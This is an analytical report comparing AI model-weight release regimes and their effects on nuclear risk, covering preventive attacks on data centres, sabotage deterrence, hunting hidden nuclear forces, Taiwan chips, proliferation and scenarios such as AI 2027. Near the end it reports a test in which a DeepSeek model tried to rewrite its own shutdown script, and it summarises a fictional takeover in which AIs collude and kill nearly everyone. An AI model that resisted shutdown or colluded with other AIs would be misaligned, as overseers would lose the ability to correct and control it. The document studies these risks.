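Researchers have studied most of these dangers for advanced AI in general, but they rarely ask whether publishing model weights affects them. Every entry in the table is therefore an inference. The table compares the regimes with each other and assumes that the leading developers in both countries follow the same regime.

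| Route to nuclear use | Weights published promptly | Closed frontier with export controls | Only older models published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on an AI programme | Lower risk | Higher risk if one state is far ahead | Close to a closed frontier |
| Fear of a disarming first strike | Slightly lower between the US and China, higher between smaller rivals | Slightly higher between the US and China, lower between smaller rivals | Close to a closed frontier at first |
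| War over Taiwan | Little effect | Higher risk, because of the chip controls | Depends on the chip controls |
| Mistakes in a fast crisis | Higher risk | Lower risk | In between |
| New nuclear states | Higher risk | Lower risk, unless exclusion makes states want the bomb | In between |

### Attacks on a rival's AI programme

In the usual story, one government bombs another's data centres to stop it from reaching AGI. The other retaliates, and the fighting escalates until somebody uses a nuclear weapon.

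Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios for preventive war in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, and conclude that its probability is low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks, which may fall short of war.

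According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, the revised version uses four variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. A simplified rule, which is not RAND's own, shows how they fit together. Let *L* be the loss a state would suffer if a stronger rival turned on it, *q* the chance that the rival would do so, *s* the chance that an attack now would prevent this, and *C* the expected cost of attacking. An attack is worthwhile only if

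*q* × *L* × *s* > *C*.

If *q* is 50 percent, *L* is 100 and *s* is 40 percent (all invented figures), the left side is 20, so an attack with an expected loss of 10 looks worthwhile. But if it also carries a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war with a loss of 1,000, its expected loss rises by 50 and it no longer makes sense. This added risk is one reason to expect few preventive wars between nuclear powers.

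Leaders would have to guess all of these quantities, so their beliefs about AI matter greatly. The RAND study finds the danger greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they think the change will be fast and the first state will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind has time to catch up. Similarly, in an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, the more participants believed that whoever got AGI first would gain a lasting advantage, the more seriously they considered measures that could help American AI but destabilise relations with China.

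Open weights would probably make the country that is behind less likely to attack, though this is an inference. In the rule above, access to a rival's best model lowers *L*, and copies of the model that survive the bombing of a data centre lower *s*. But neither falls to zero as long as Beijing can still fear the next, unpublished model.

China might not want to attack anyway. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), suggests that China could let the United States reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use. An attack would hinder that plan, whereas espionage would help it. By inference, open weights would also help, and a closed frontier would make China more dependent on espionage.

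Burdette and Demelash find that a leader with a monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack than a laggard is. This complicates the case for a closed frontier, whose supporters tend to focus on what a laggard might do to the leader. The finding seems plausible, because a laggard would have to start a war over a technology that nobody has used yet, while a state that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose and might have better weapons to protect it.

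Export controls could therefore create the conditions for war if they work. The longer they keep China behind, the closer the United States comes to a monopoly that it might want to defend by force. If China then began to catch up, the United States would have to choose between losing the monopoly and attacking, and China would know this. This is an inference from Burdette and Demelash's ranking, which doesn't cover export controls. A hybrid regime would not help much, because releasing a year-old model wouldn't end a monopoly on AGI.

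The early nuclear era is somewhat reassuring. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. Its leaders did not want another war and thought the public would not tolerate a surprise nuclear attack. Also, no one has a monopoly on frontier AI as of December 2026.

Mueller also considers rewarding a rival for not attacking, and the volume's editors give technology-sharing agreements as an example. Open weights are a poor reward because a developer can't take them back after an attack. A hybrid regime would work better in principle, since the leader could make each new release conditional on peace. But an older model would hardly satisfy a government that feared for its survival.

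### Deterrence by sabotage

Under mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to deter any state from a bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other would retaliate. A nuclear power retaliates after an obvious attack, but a state relying on MAIM has to act before its rival finishes its AI project. It must know how close the rival is and be able to stop the project without starting a major war.

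Deterrence of this kind assumes that there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect, and that an attack at that point would prevent smarter AI. David Abecassis examines these requirements in *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI. Wildeford and Delaney reject the deterrence proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. All three doubt, among other things, that powerful states would have the foresight to consider such drastic action in time.

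*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is hard to believe because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, partly because it isn't obvious how much progress would warrant an attack.

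*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM in AI Frontiers, answers that national security officials will understand the stakes. If a state let AI design its own successors with minimal human oversight, even its allies would have reason to fear that the state would lose control. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, expects China to follow American projects closely, since American security probably won't be good enough to keep Chinese spies out. But it adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence, so China might see the progress and not be alarmed.

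The critics have the stronger argument about thresholds. In 1949, American weather aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test, yet some senior officials still did not believe the test had happened. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, cites this case and predicts that there will be no equally clear signal when the first superintelligence appears. Two governments could disagree by years about how close the same project was to superintelligence.

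Sabotage can't remove a capability once the weights have been widely copied, but it could still delay the next model, because training one takes a large concentration of chips and electricity. Keeping the weights private changes the effect of sabotage less than it might seem, since a careful developer would have backup copies elsewhere. Under either policy, an attack would mainly destroy computers.

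Open weights would weaken MAIM more by adding possible targets. If many organisations start from a published model near the frontier, a state has more projects to watch, and stopping one achieves less. Some projects may be in countries it does not want to bomb. This suggests that prompt open releases make sabotage less tempting but also less useful as a deterrent. A closed frontier suits MAIM best, but it leaves a few data centres that look worth attacking.

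Other RAND proposals also conflict with MAIM, which needs American data centres to remain vulnerable. The study of preventive attack recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no single strike could stop American progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the US AI industry more resilient, whoever is winning the race. Resilience seems safer, because it can reduce the temptation to attack without anyone having to judge when a rival has gone too far.

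### Whether AI could find hidden nuclear forces

A state has a second-strike capability if it can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of its own. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe three ways an attacker could remove that capability. It could find and destroy all of the state's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences good enough to stop any that survived an attack.

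Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar hardly works in seawater. Searchers rely mostly on low-frequency sound, which the sea distorts and shipping noise drowns out. Submarines have collided because neither crew heard the other. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and direct underwater drones, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could ruin the attack.

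Missile launchers on lorries are more exposed. The United States has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China has paraded many of its launchers through Beijing, so AI could learn what they look like and greatly reduce the area to search. Cheap countermeasures exist here too, such as netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster lorries.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran gave some idea of what such a hunt involves. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes American drones searching for hidden missiles and drones while the Iranians tried to fire them first. US forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, with AI helping to track and choose them, but Iran kept firing. An attacker that destroys hidden missiles one by one over weeks is still far from being able to destroy a nuclear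 arsenal in minutes.

The arithmetic favours the defender. If an attacker has to destroy 100 separate targets and has an independent 99 percent chance with each, it destroys all of them with a probability of

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

China has about 600 warheads, so even an attack that destroyed 95 percent of them would leave 30. But each warhead's chance of surviving isn't really independent of the others'. A single cyberattack on the command network might make many weapons unusable at once, so such an attack is perhaps the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence.

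The political scientist James Fearon, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks deterrence would survive that too. Governments can disconnect nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now. Cutting communications works only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. No one can rehearse a first strike against the real target, and Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance that thousands of untested steps would all succeed.

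Perfect missile defence looks harder still. The enemy can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs into the country instead. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that bypasses missile defences. A colleague of Fearon's suggests that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the great powers could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

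AI also helps states hide their nuclear forces. The Modern War Institute expects it to speed up the contest between hiders and finders without ending it. Underwater drones could imitate the signature of a missile submarine, and AI could insert false images into satellite feeds. A state might occasionally gain an advantage, but it would probably be brief, and neither side could be sure of it at the time.

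### Fear without a real first-strike capability

A government can act dangerously because it mistakenly believes it is vulnerable. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than what AI can do. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, warns that a state which thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear forces may feel it has to strike first.

Fearon thinks a calm, premeditated first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to fire. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a state loses 100 if its enemy strikes first, 90 if it strikes first itself, and nothing if nobody fires. Striking first is better only if the state thinks the chance of an enemy strike is above 90 percent. If its generals believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI would let them destroy most of the enemy's missiles, they may expect to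 lose only 50 by striking first, which lowers the threshold to 50 percent. The enemy can work this out too, so it has more reason to expect an attack and to fire early.

The danger would be greatest if AI improved faster than governments could protect their forces. Winter-Levy calls such periods windows of vulnerability. A country that filled the ocean with sensors or built a huge missile shield would give its rivals plenty of warning. But if it used AI to learn more from intelligence it already had, its rivals might not notice. They could miss a breakthrough, or prepare for one that hadn't happened.

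AI Frontiers points out that China deters the United States with about 16 percent as many warheads, yet policymakers seem to regard second place in AI as total defeat. A government that thinks this way may respond to a rival's AI lead by building more missiles or putting its forces on higher alert, even if the lead gives the rival no real first-strike capability. Fearon agrees that efforts to restore a threatened second-strike capability can themselves be dangerous.

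Published weights would probably reduce this fear a little between the United States and China. Chinese officers could test an American model on photographs of their own launchers and learn which disguises worked. Under a closed frontier, they could not run these tests and would remain uncertain. The effect is likely to be small, because the software used to find submarines depends on secret data and sensors that no developer publishes. A hybrid regime would let them test only an older model, so they would learn little about a sudden breakthrough.

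Smaller nuclear rivals could be affected more. The Modern War Institute asks what would happen if advanced tracking and targeting systems spread to South Korea, which already plans to use conventional weapons against the North's nuclear forces. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system. If open weights made North Korea's launchers easier to find, it might give itself even less time to decide whether to launch. This inference assumes that general-purpose models are useful for targeting and that South Korea couldn't build or buy something as good. The second assumption is doubtful for such an advanced country, so the inference may fit other regional rivals better.

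### Taiwan and the supply of chips

Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that train American models. If China blockaded or invaded the island, the United States would have to decide whether to fight another nuclear power.

Fearon compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more has an advantage, and the danger grows when both care intensely. Fearon gives Taiwan as an example. By inference, dependence on Taiwanese chips would make a crisis over the island more dangerous if it made Washington more determined to defend it.

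AI could also affect the fighting. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack, but expects AI to favour defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. An attack on data centres could be a result of war instead of its cause. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either power might attack the other's AI industry to weaken the other side or put pressure on its government.

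Chip controls probably affect the risk of nuclear war more than the decision to publish weights does. When Chinese companies could buy the best Taiwanese chips, a war that wrecked the factories would have hurt AI developers in both China and the United States. Tighter controls leave Chinese developers with less to lose, so more of the damage would fall on their American competitors. At the margin, strict export controls therefore make disrupting Taiwan's factories more attractive to Beijing. This effect is unlikely to be decisive on its own, because China would still face enormous military and economic losses.

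If weights were published, countries with the same model would still compete for computing power, so the chips would be at least as valuable as before. A government that chose open weights or a hybrid regime but kept strict chip controls would therefore have much the same Taiwan problem as under a closed frontier. New factories in the United States would make American developers less vulnerable, but replacing Taiwan's output would take years.

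### Faster decisions and smaller wars

According to AI Frontiers, governments are unlikely to let an AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, a danger often raised in newspapers. Language models did use nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises in a study from King's College London, but American law calls for human control of nuclear decisions, and Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. Few leaders would want to hand over the most important decision of their lives. None of the more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces was for a system to make nuclear decisions.

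Russia is a partial exception because it reportedly keeps Perimeter, a Soviet system that can pass on authority to launch if an attack cuts off the leadership. Even where people make the decision, AI may select the warnings and advice they see. The Modern War Institute notes that governments promise to keep humans "in the loop" without saying whether that covers the assessment of early warnings. The American system for nuclear command and communications has more than 250 parts, automated to varying degrees.

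A more immediate problem is that leaders may have less time to respond to a warning of attack. They have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check the warning and decide what to do. Manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which rely partly on AI to steer, can cut this to less than ten. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials had days to reconsider, and they dropped some of their most dangerous early ideas. Publishing the weights of a language model would hardly affect this danger, because missile guidance is a separate technology.

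Open weights could matter more for deception. Leaders of nuclear powers have already reacted to AI-generated images, and a fake video of a missile launch could do great harm in a crisis. Publishing a model's weights presumably raises this risk, because nobody can block such uses of a downloaded copy. However, many open models can already produce convincing fakes.

An enemy can also fool a military model more easily if it was built on published weights than if it is closed. With the same weights, the enemy can test images or messages in private until one fools the model, then use it in a crisis. If the model sorts early warnings, this could cause a false alarm or a missed attack. A military can reduce the danger by retraining the model on secret data or checking its output against unrelated sensors, but the longer the original model has been public, the more time the enemy has had to run tests.

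In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps sees more danger in a long period of uncertainty about AI than in its arrival, and thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage disagrees, arguing that haste makes developers neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument gives some support to open weights, since the information they provide could reduce that uncertainty. They would help less during a crisis, when each side most wants to know about systems the other has never released.

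A crisis might also begin in a smaller war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe how such a war could draw in great powers on opposite sides. They express the risk as

conflict rate × involvement rate × escalation rate × (1 − de-escalation rate).

Small changes in several factors can add up. Imagine ten new conflicts a year, with great powers taking opposite sides in 10 percent of them. If 5 percent of those begin to escalate and diplomats calm 90 percent of these, the result is

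10 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005,

or one great-power war in 200 years. If AI raised the escalation rate to 7.5 percent and lowered the success of diplomacy to 80 percent, the rate would triple to 0.015. These figures are invented. Kempkey and colleagues judge only the direction of such changes, and conclude that more small wars would probably make great-power war likelier as AI advances.

They mention India and Pakistan, Sudan and the South China Sea as dangerous cases. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Yet no proxy war led to a great-power war during the Cold War, which they attribute to careful crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded. Leaders then had hours to decide and could quietly restrain the forces they supported, but AI may reduce both advantages.

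Kempkey and colleagues' argument depends on small states and armed groups getting capable AI, and they name open-weight releases as one way that could happen. This is one of the few links in the sources between release policy and great-power war. It implies that releasing weights promptly raises the risk and that keeping frontier models closed lowers it, provided the combatants have no good substitute. A mixed policy would delay the effect until they got a comparable model. How much any of this changes the risk of nuclear war is still a guess, because most great-power confrontations have ended without nuclear war.

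### AI help for new nuclear states

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Each new one adds an arsenal that someone might use or lose control of, and its enemies may attack before it finishes its first bomb. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 to stop Iran from building a bomb.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, treat nuclear proliferation as a contest between technologies that help a state build nuclear weapons in secret and technologies that help others detect the effort. AI could explain how to design a warhead, arrange centrifuges or reprocess spent fuel, work that used to require experienced specialists. Better software and 3D printing could reduce the need for large factories and suspicious imports. But AI can also search satellite images and trade records for signs of a secret programme.

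They measure the balance with an index,

RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*),

where *P* is a state's ability to avoid detection at time *t* and *D* is the world's ability to detect it. They start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so the index is −30 and detection has the advantage. They expect *P* to grow quickly with commercial AI and then level off, while *D* rises in jumps, usually after a crisis. Inspectors gained wider powers, for example, only after the world discovered in 1991 how much of its nuclear programme Iraq had hidden.

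That difference in timing could create dangerous periods. Suppose *P* climbs to 60 while *D* stays at 50. A government might decide that it could now hide a programme, and make substantial progress towards a bomb before a scandal pushed *D* up to 70. The numbers are abstract, and Allison and Herzog offer the index to organise the problem, not to make predictions.

They warn that open-source AI might make it possible within a few years to design a weapon by computer and enrich uranium covertly. That fairly directly supports the view that open weights raise the risk. A closed developer can refuse to help and can notice if a customer keeps asking about centrifuges. It might also alert an intelligence agency, so a hosted model could help detection as well as limit assistance. These advantages are inferences, and they disappear if an equally good model is free to download.

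The effect may be smaller, for two reasons. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce them are still much easier to detect than weapon assembly. Allison and Herzog also cite Montgomery's argument that states may struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes, as they often have before. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI spreads more easily because many countries already have people who know how to use it.

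A hybrid regime would protect against this danger only if it chose which models to release based on their safety. A rule that only delayed publication by twelve months would do little to slow a government that planned to spend ten years on a bomb. Developers could make more difference by removing nuclear expertise from a model before publishing it, or by refusing to publish a model that had it. Fearon thinks the United States and China share an interest in keeping such capabilities from spreading, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. But the civilian uses of AI make monitoring much harder.

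A closed frontier could make some governments want nuclear weapons more. Fearon observes that nuclear weapons keep North Korea safe from invasion by far richer and stronger countries, and expects them to protect a state even against an enemy with AGI. A government shut out of the best AI could therefore seek a bomb. Open weights might make that government feel less vulnerable, but would also make a bomb easier to build. No source measures which effect is stronger. For most countries, release policy probably changes how easily they could build a bomb more than whether they want one, because that desire already depends so heavily on alliances, sanctions and local enemies.

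### What a useful forecast would have to separate

Burdette and Demelash's judgement that war is unlikely concerns AGI in general, and Kempkey and colleagues don't estimate the risk of great-power war. Neither work gives a probability of nuclear war for each release regime. To compare the regimes, forecasters would have to assume the same period and AI capabilities in each case and change only who could download the models.

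Even a careful conditional forecast could mislead readers about the effect of release policy. Suppose experts give a 2 percent chance of nuclear use by 2035 if China keeps publishing its best weights and a 4 percent chance if it stops. The whole difference could come from much worse relations with the United States, which might also be why China stopped publishing. Forecasters would need to estimate the risk if a government changed its release policy while relations stayed the same. They would also have to specify which countries changed policy, since an American decision to keep models closed does little to stop proliferation while Chinese developers publish models nearly as good.

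## How the scenarios change when their assumptions change

The same release policy could either calm or intensify the AI race. Much depends on how fast AI improves and what rivals believe about it, and no release policy fully controls either.

### The assumptions behind the comparison

As of December 2026, six conditions shape what each regime would do:

1. American developers lead and Chinese developers follow.
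2. The best open models trail the best closed ones by months.
3. AI is not yet making its own development many times faster.
4. Neither government acts as if AI will soon give one side a decisive advantage.
5. Chinese developers keep publishing strong models.
6. Governments can enforce their controls, at least in part, and companies keep some of their safety promises.

If Chinese developers took the lead, many of the arguments would reverse. American chip controls would no longer protect an American lead, and Washington would have more reason than Beijing to want the best models published.

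The gap could also widen. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that open models would fall much further behind because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances. That had not happened by late 2026. Estimates of the gap then ranged from about three to eight months, though they exclude unpublished models.

If progress speeds up, a gap of the same length can mean much more. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe month by month how AI might come to exceed human abilities. By August 2027 in their story, the leading Chinese company is two months behind its American rival, OpenBrain. But OpenBrain's AI makes research on better algorithms go 25 times as fast, so two months are worth

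2 × 25 = 50 months

of progress at the ordinary pace, or more than four years.

In *AI 2027*, defence officials start to take seriously the idea that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence only after AI has taken over most AI research. Real officials might do so years earlier, before the danger was real, or so late that a country had already gained and lost a huge AI lead without a crisis.

Beijing's October proposal for export controls put the fifth condition in doubt. According to the Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the proposal shows that Beijing can stop the releases, even though it isn't doing so now. On 3 December DeepSeek published its own policy, described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company will compare each new model with the best open and closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological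 hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

A model that is weaker than the best open model in an area is L1 in that area, and DeepSeek can publish it under standard procedures. A model that matches the best open model but not the best closed one is L2, and needs further safety work and an ethics committee's approval. A model that matches the best closed model in any area is L3, and DeepSeek will publish it only if tests show a safety margin below critical thresholds. DeepSeek will run these tests without the filters it uses on its own servers, because the published weights don't include them. In tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without such filters and 12 percent of the time with them.

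Under the policy, DeepSeek can publish fairly freely while it is behind but faces its strictest test once it catches up. The policy sets no fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the company is following the policy.

The United States could quickly bring back export controls on model weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the legal authority for the abandoned 2025 rule, which covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, is still in place. Chip smuggling suggests that such a control would be harder to enforce than to write.

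Some recent evidence suggests that companies will slow down for safety. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai, Liu Xiaojie (2026) says that OpenAI paused training internal models to meet its safety standards. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to gain time for safeguards. That delay could be a real sacrifice when the best open model is only about three months behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed considering a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Liu still doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

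### Three regimes in three worlds

The table covers three cases. Under steady progress, AI improves at about its recent pace and rivals stay a few months apart. Under rapid self-improvement, the leader's AI speeds up its own development and the gap widens. Under near parity, the best American and Chinese models are within weeks of each other.

No source compares the regimes in this way, so every entry is an inference from research on AI races and on routes to nuclear war. "Higher" and "lower" compare the regimes within one world. Each entry assumes that the leading developers in both countries follow the same regime.

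| World | Regime | Race intensity | Nuclear risk | Assumption carrying the result | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | Open weights | Slightly higher | Slightly higher | Published models reach rivals and small states that have nothing as good | Users abroad already have equally good models when the weights appear |
| Steady progress | Closed frontier with export controls | Slightly lower | Slightly lower, except over Taiwan | Beijing can tolerate being a few months behind | Beijing treats the chip controls as a threat to its survival |
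| Steady progress | Older models only | Close to a closed frontier | Close to a closed frontier | Tests catch dangerous models before release | A published model gives dangerous help that the tests missed |
| Rapid self-improvement | Open weights | Higher | Lower between the US and China, higher elsewhere | The leader publishes each new model at once | The leader keeps its best model for AI research in-house |
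| Rapid self-improvement | Closed frontier with export controls | Lower once the laggard gives up | Higher between the US and China, lower elsewhere | The laggard sees that it can't catch up | The laggard spends more on catching up and makes no threats |
| Rapid self-improvement | Older models only | Close to a closed frontier | Close to a closed frontier | Older models are too weak to help or reassure the laggard | The laggard accepts limits in return for scheduled releases |
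| Near parity | Open weights | Lower | Lower between the US and China, higher elsewhere | Each government believes it has seen the other's best models | Spies report much stronger hidden models |
| Near parity | Closed frontier with export controls | Higher | Higher between the US and China, lower elsewhere | Neither side can check how close the other is | The two governments exchange reliable test results |
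| Near parity | Older models only | In between | In between | Both sides keep to their release schedules | One side misses a date and the other stops publishing |

Open weights look best when countries are near parity in AI. The gap between them is then tiny whatever anyone publishes, so publishing mainly reduces what a country loses by coming second. But near parity is also when DeepSeek's policy would make publication hardest, because most of its top models would probably match the best closed ones in at least one of the four areas. Chinese releases could therefore end under the conditions that most favor open weights.

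Open weights are even less likely to last under rapid self-improvement, because a company whose AI has just begun to speed up its research has a strong reason to keep that AI to itself. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does not release Agent-2, which triples the pace of the company's work on algorithms. The entry for open weights under rapid self-improvement therefore describes a policy that few leaders would choose.

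Under a closed frontier in the same world, the race becomes less intense but the risk of nuclear war rises, because a country that falls behind and gives up competing may turn to force.

A regime can also change how likely each scenario is. Strict chip controls make a wide gap more likely, while open weights make near parity more likely. Invented scores for nuclear risk illustrate how much this could matter.

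| Regime | Steady progress | Rapid self-improvement | Near parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier with export controls | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Open weights | 2 | 4 | 2 |

If the three worlds have chances of 60, 20 and 20 percent under either regime, the average risks are equal:

closed: 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.4

open: 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.4

If export controls raise the chance of rapid self-improvement with a widening gap to 30 percent and lower the chance of near parity to 10 percent, the average for a closed frontier rises to 2.7, and open weights look safer. A closed frontier could look safer again if steady progress had more than a 60 percent chance. Commey's ranking of release policies was also sensitive to the ranges chosen for its inputs.

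### Open models in AI 2027 and other scenarios

Published scenarios don't help much in choosing between the regimes, because the best-known ones contain little about open models. Andrew Dickson (2025) objects in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…* that they present the future as a struggle among one or two leading companies and governments. Dickson makes the same objection to *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* and says that *Situational Awareness* treats open models as a side note.

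Dickson's main worry is that if open models trail the frontier by twelve months, anyone can download a model with the abilities that frightened the leading laboratory a year earlier, and run it without safeguards. North Korea, Iran and Russia might never train a frontier model, but they could combine a slightly older one with their existing weapons and hackers. Slowing the frontier might increase this danger, because the world would wait longer for AI strong enough to defend against it.

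*AI 2027* refers to open models only twice. In the story's early 2026, several rival AIs match OpenBrain's earlier public model, "including an open-weights model", and activists "talk about UBI and open source", where UBI means universal basic income. Dickson therefore overstates the point by claiming that the scenario doesn't mention open models, but the criticism is right in substance because neither reference affects the plot.

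Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, replied in the comments. Kokotajlo thinks that open models will be too weak to build a "super virus" by themselves before 2028, and that few groups want one anyway. Kokotajlo would be much more concerned by evidence of ten groups with the motive but not the expertise. In 2028 a minor laboratory might publish a model as good as OpenBrain's from February 2027, but Kokotajlo argues that by then superintelligent AIs with access to American intelligence data would probably find any terrorists who used it, and could limit the damage if they didn't find them. Kokotajlo wasn't confident about this, and said that the authors had thought about the question only a little and had very limited space.

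The reply is more convincing for one of the story's two endings. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, and an outside tester finds that a retrained version gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions for a biological weapon. If open models were still three to eight months behind, an equivalent would become available for download between October 2027 and March 2028.

In the "race" ending, people have lost any realistic chance of controlling AI by the end of 2027, so a downloadable Agent-3-mini might hardly matter. But in the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts down its most advanced AI that autumn and goes back to weaker ones. According to Dickson, the public doesn't get superintelligent AI until mid-2028, so terrorists could have the dangerous model for months before the defenders Kokotajlo relies on are ready. Open developers might take longer than they do today if they had no AI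 researchers of their own, but the story should have explained why nothing went wrong.

Dickson returned to the subject in February 2026 in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*. Kokotajlo's answer seems to require worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, and Dickson asks why the story omits such an enormous change. Other governments would probably resist this surveillance even if the United States had the technology for it. Dickson also finds no mention of open models in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's nearly 20,000-word essay proposing defences against AI risks. Most of those defences assume the developer can still control who uses a model.

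*AI 2027* is more useful as a picture of a closed frontier with export controls. China catches up by stealing Agent-2's weights, and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Later, the Pentagon draws up plans to strike Chinese data centres while Chinese hawks call for action against Taiwan. The race ending also includes underwater drones that follow nuclear submarines, ready to destroy them all at once. Nobody starts a nuclear war in that ending because the two countries' AIs make a deal. The AIs later kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. The story can't show whether open weights would have prevented the crisis, since nobody in it publishes a frontier model.

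Some scenarios give open models a larger role. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from a European think tank, sorts its scenarios by how fast AI improves and how few developers control the most advanced systems. In "Plateau", progress stalls and American investment dries up, while Europe builds on open-source models. By 2027 people are running small, cheap models on local machines. Open models matter more when the most advanced systems aren't pulling further ahead of them. But if progress is rapid, there are still months when a dangerous older model is public and the new defences aren't ready.

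### Why detail makes a scenario less likely

A story about nuclear war could easily need five assumptions: China stays behind, AI starts to improve itself, Beijing thinks the American lead will be decisive, export controls keep working, and neither side agrees to inspections. Four independent assumptions with a 70 percent chance each are all true about 24 percent of the time, and a fifth lowers the probability to

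0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

The assumptions in a real scenario are rarely independent. If the five always came true together, the scenario would have a 70 percent chance. If some of them conflicted, it could have less than 17 percent. For example, if near parity and continued Chinese releases each had a 70 percent chance and were independent, both would happen 49 percent of the time. If near parity instead cut the chance of continued releases to 60 percent, both would happen 42 percent of the time.

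People often find a story more believable as it gains detail, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), partly with professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, although the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

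Imagining several scenarios in detail can lead people to overestimate how likely they are. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock had experts work through detailed possible futures for countries they knew well. Afterward, they often found too many of these futures plausible and gave them probabilities that added up to more than 100 percent. A reader who imagines each of the nine situations in the table above could make the same mistake.

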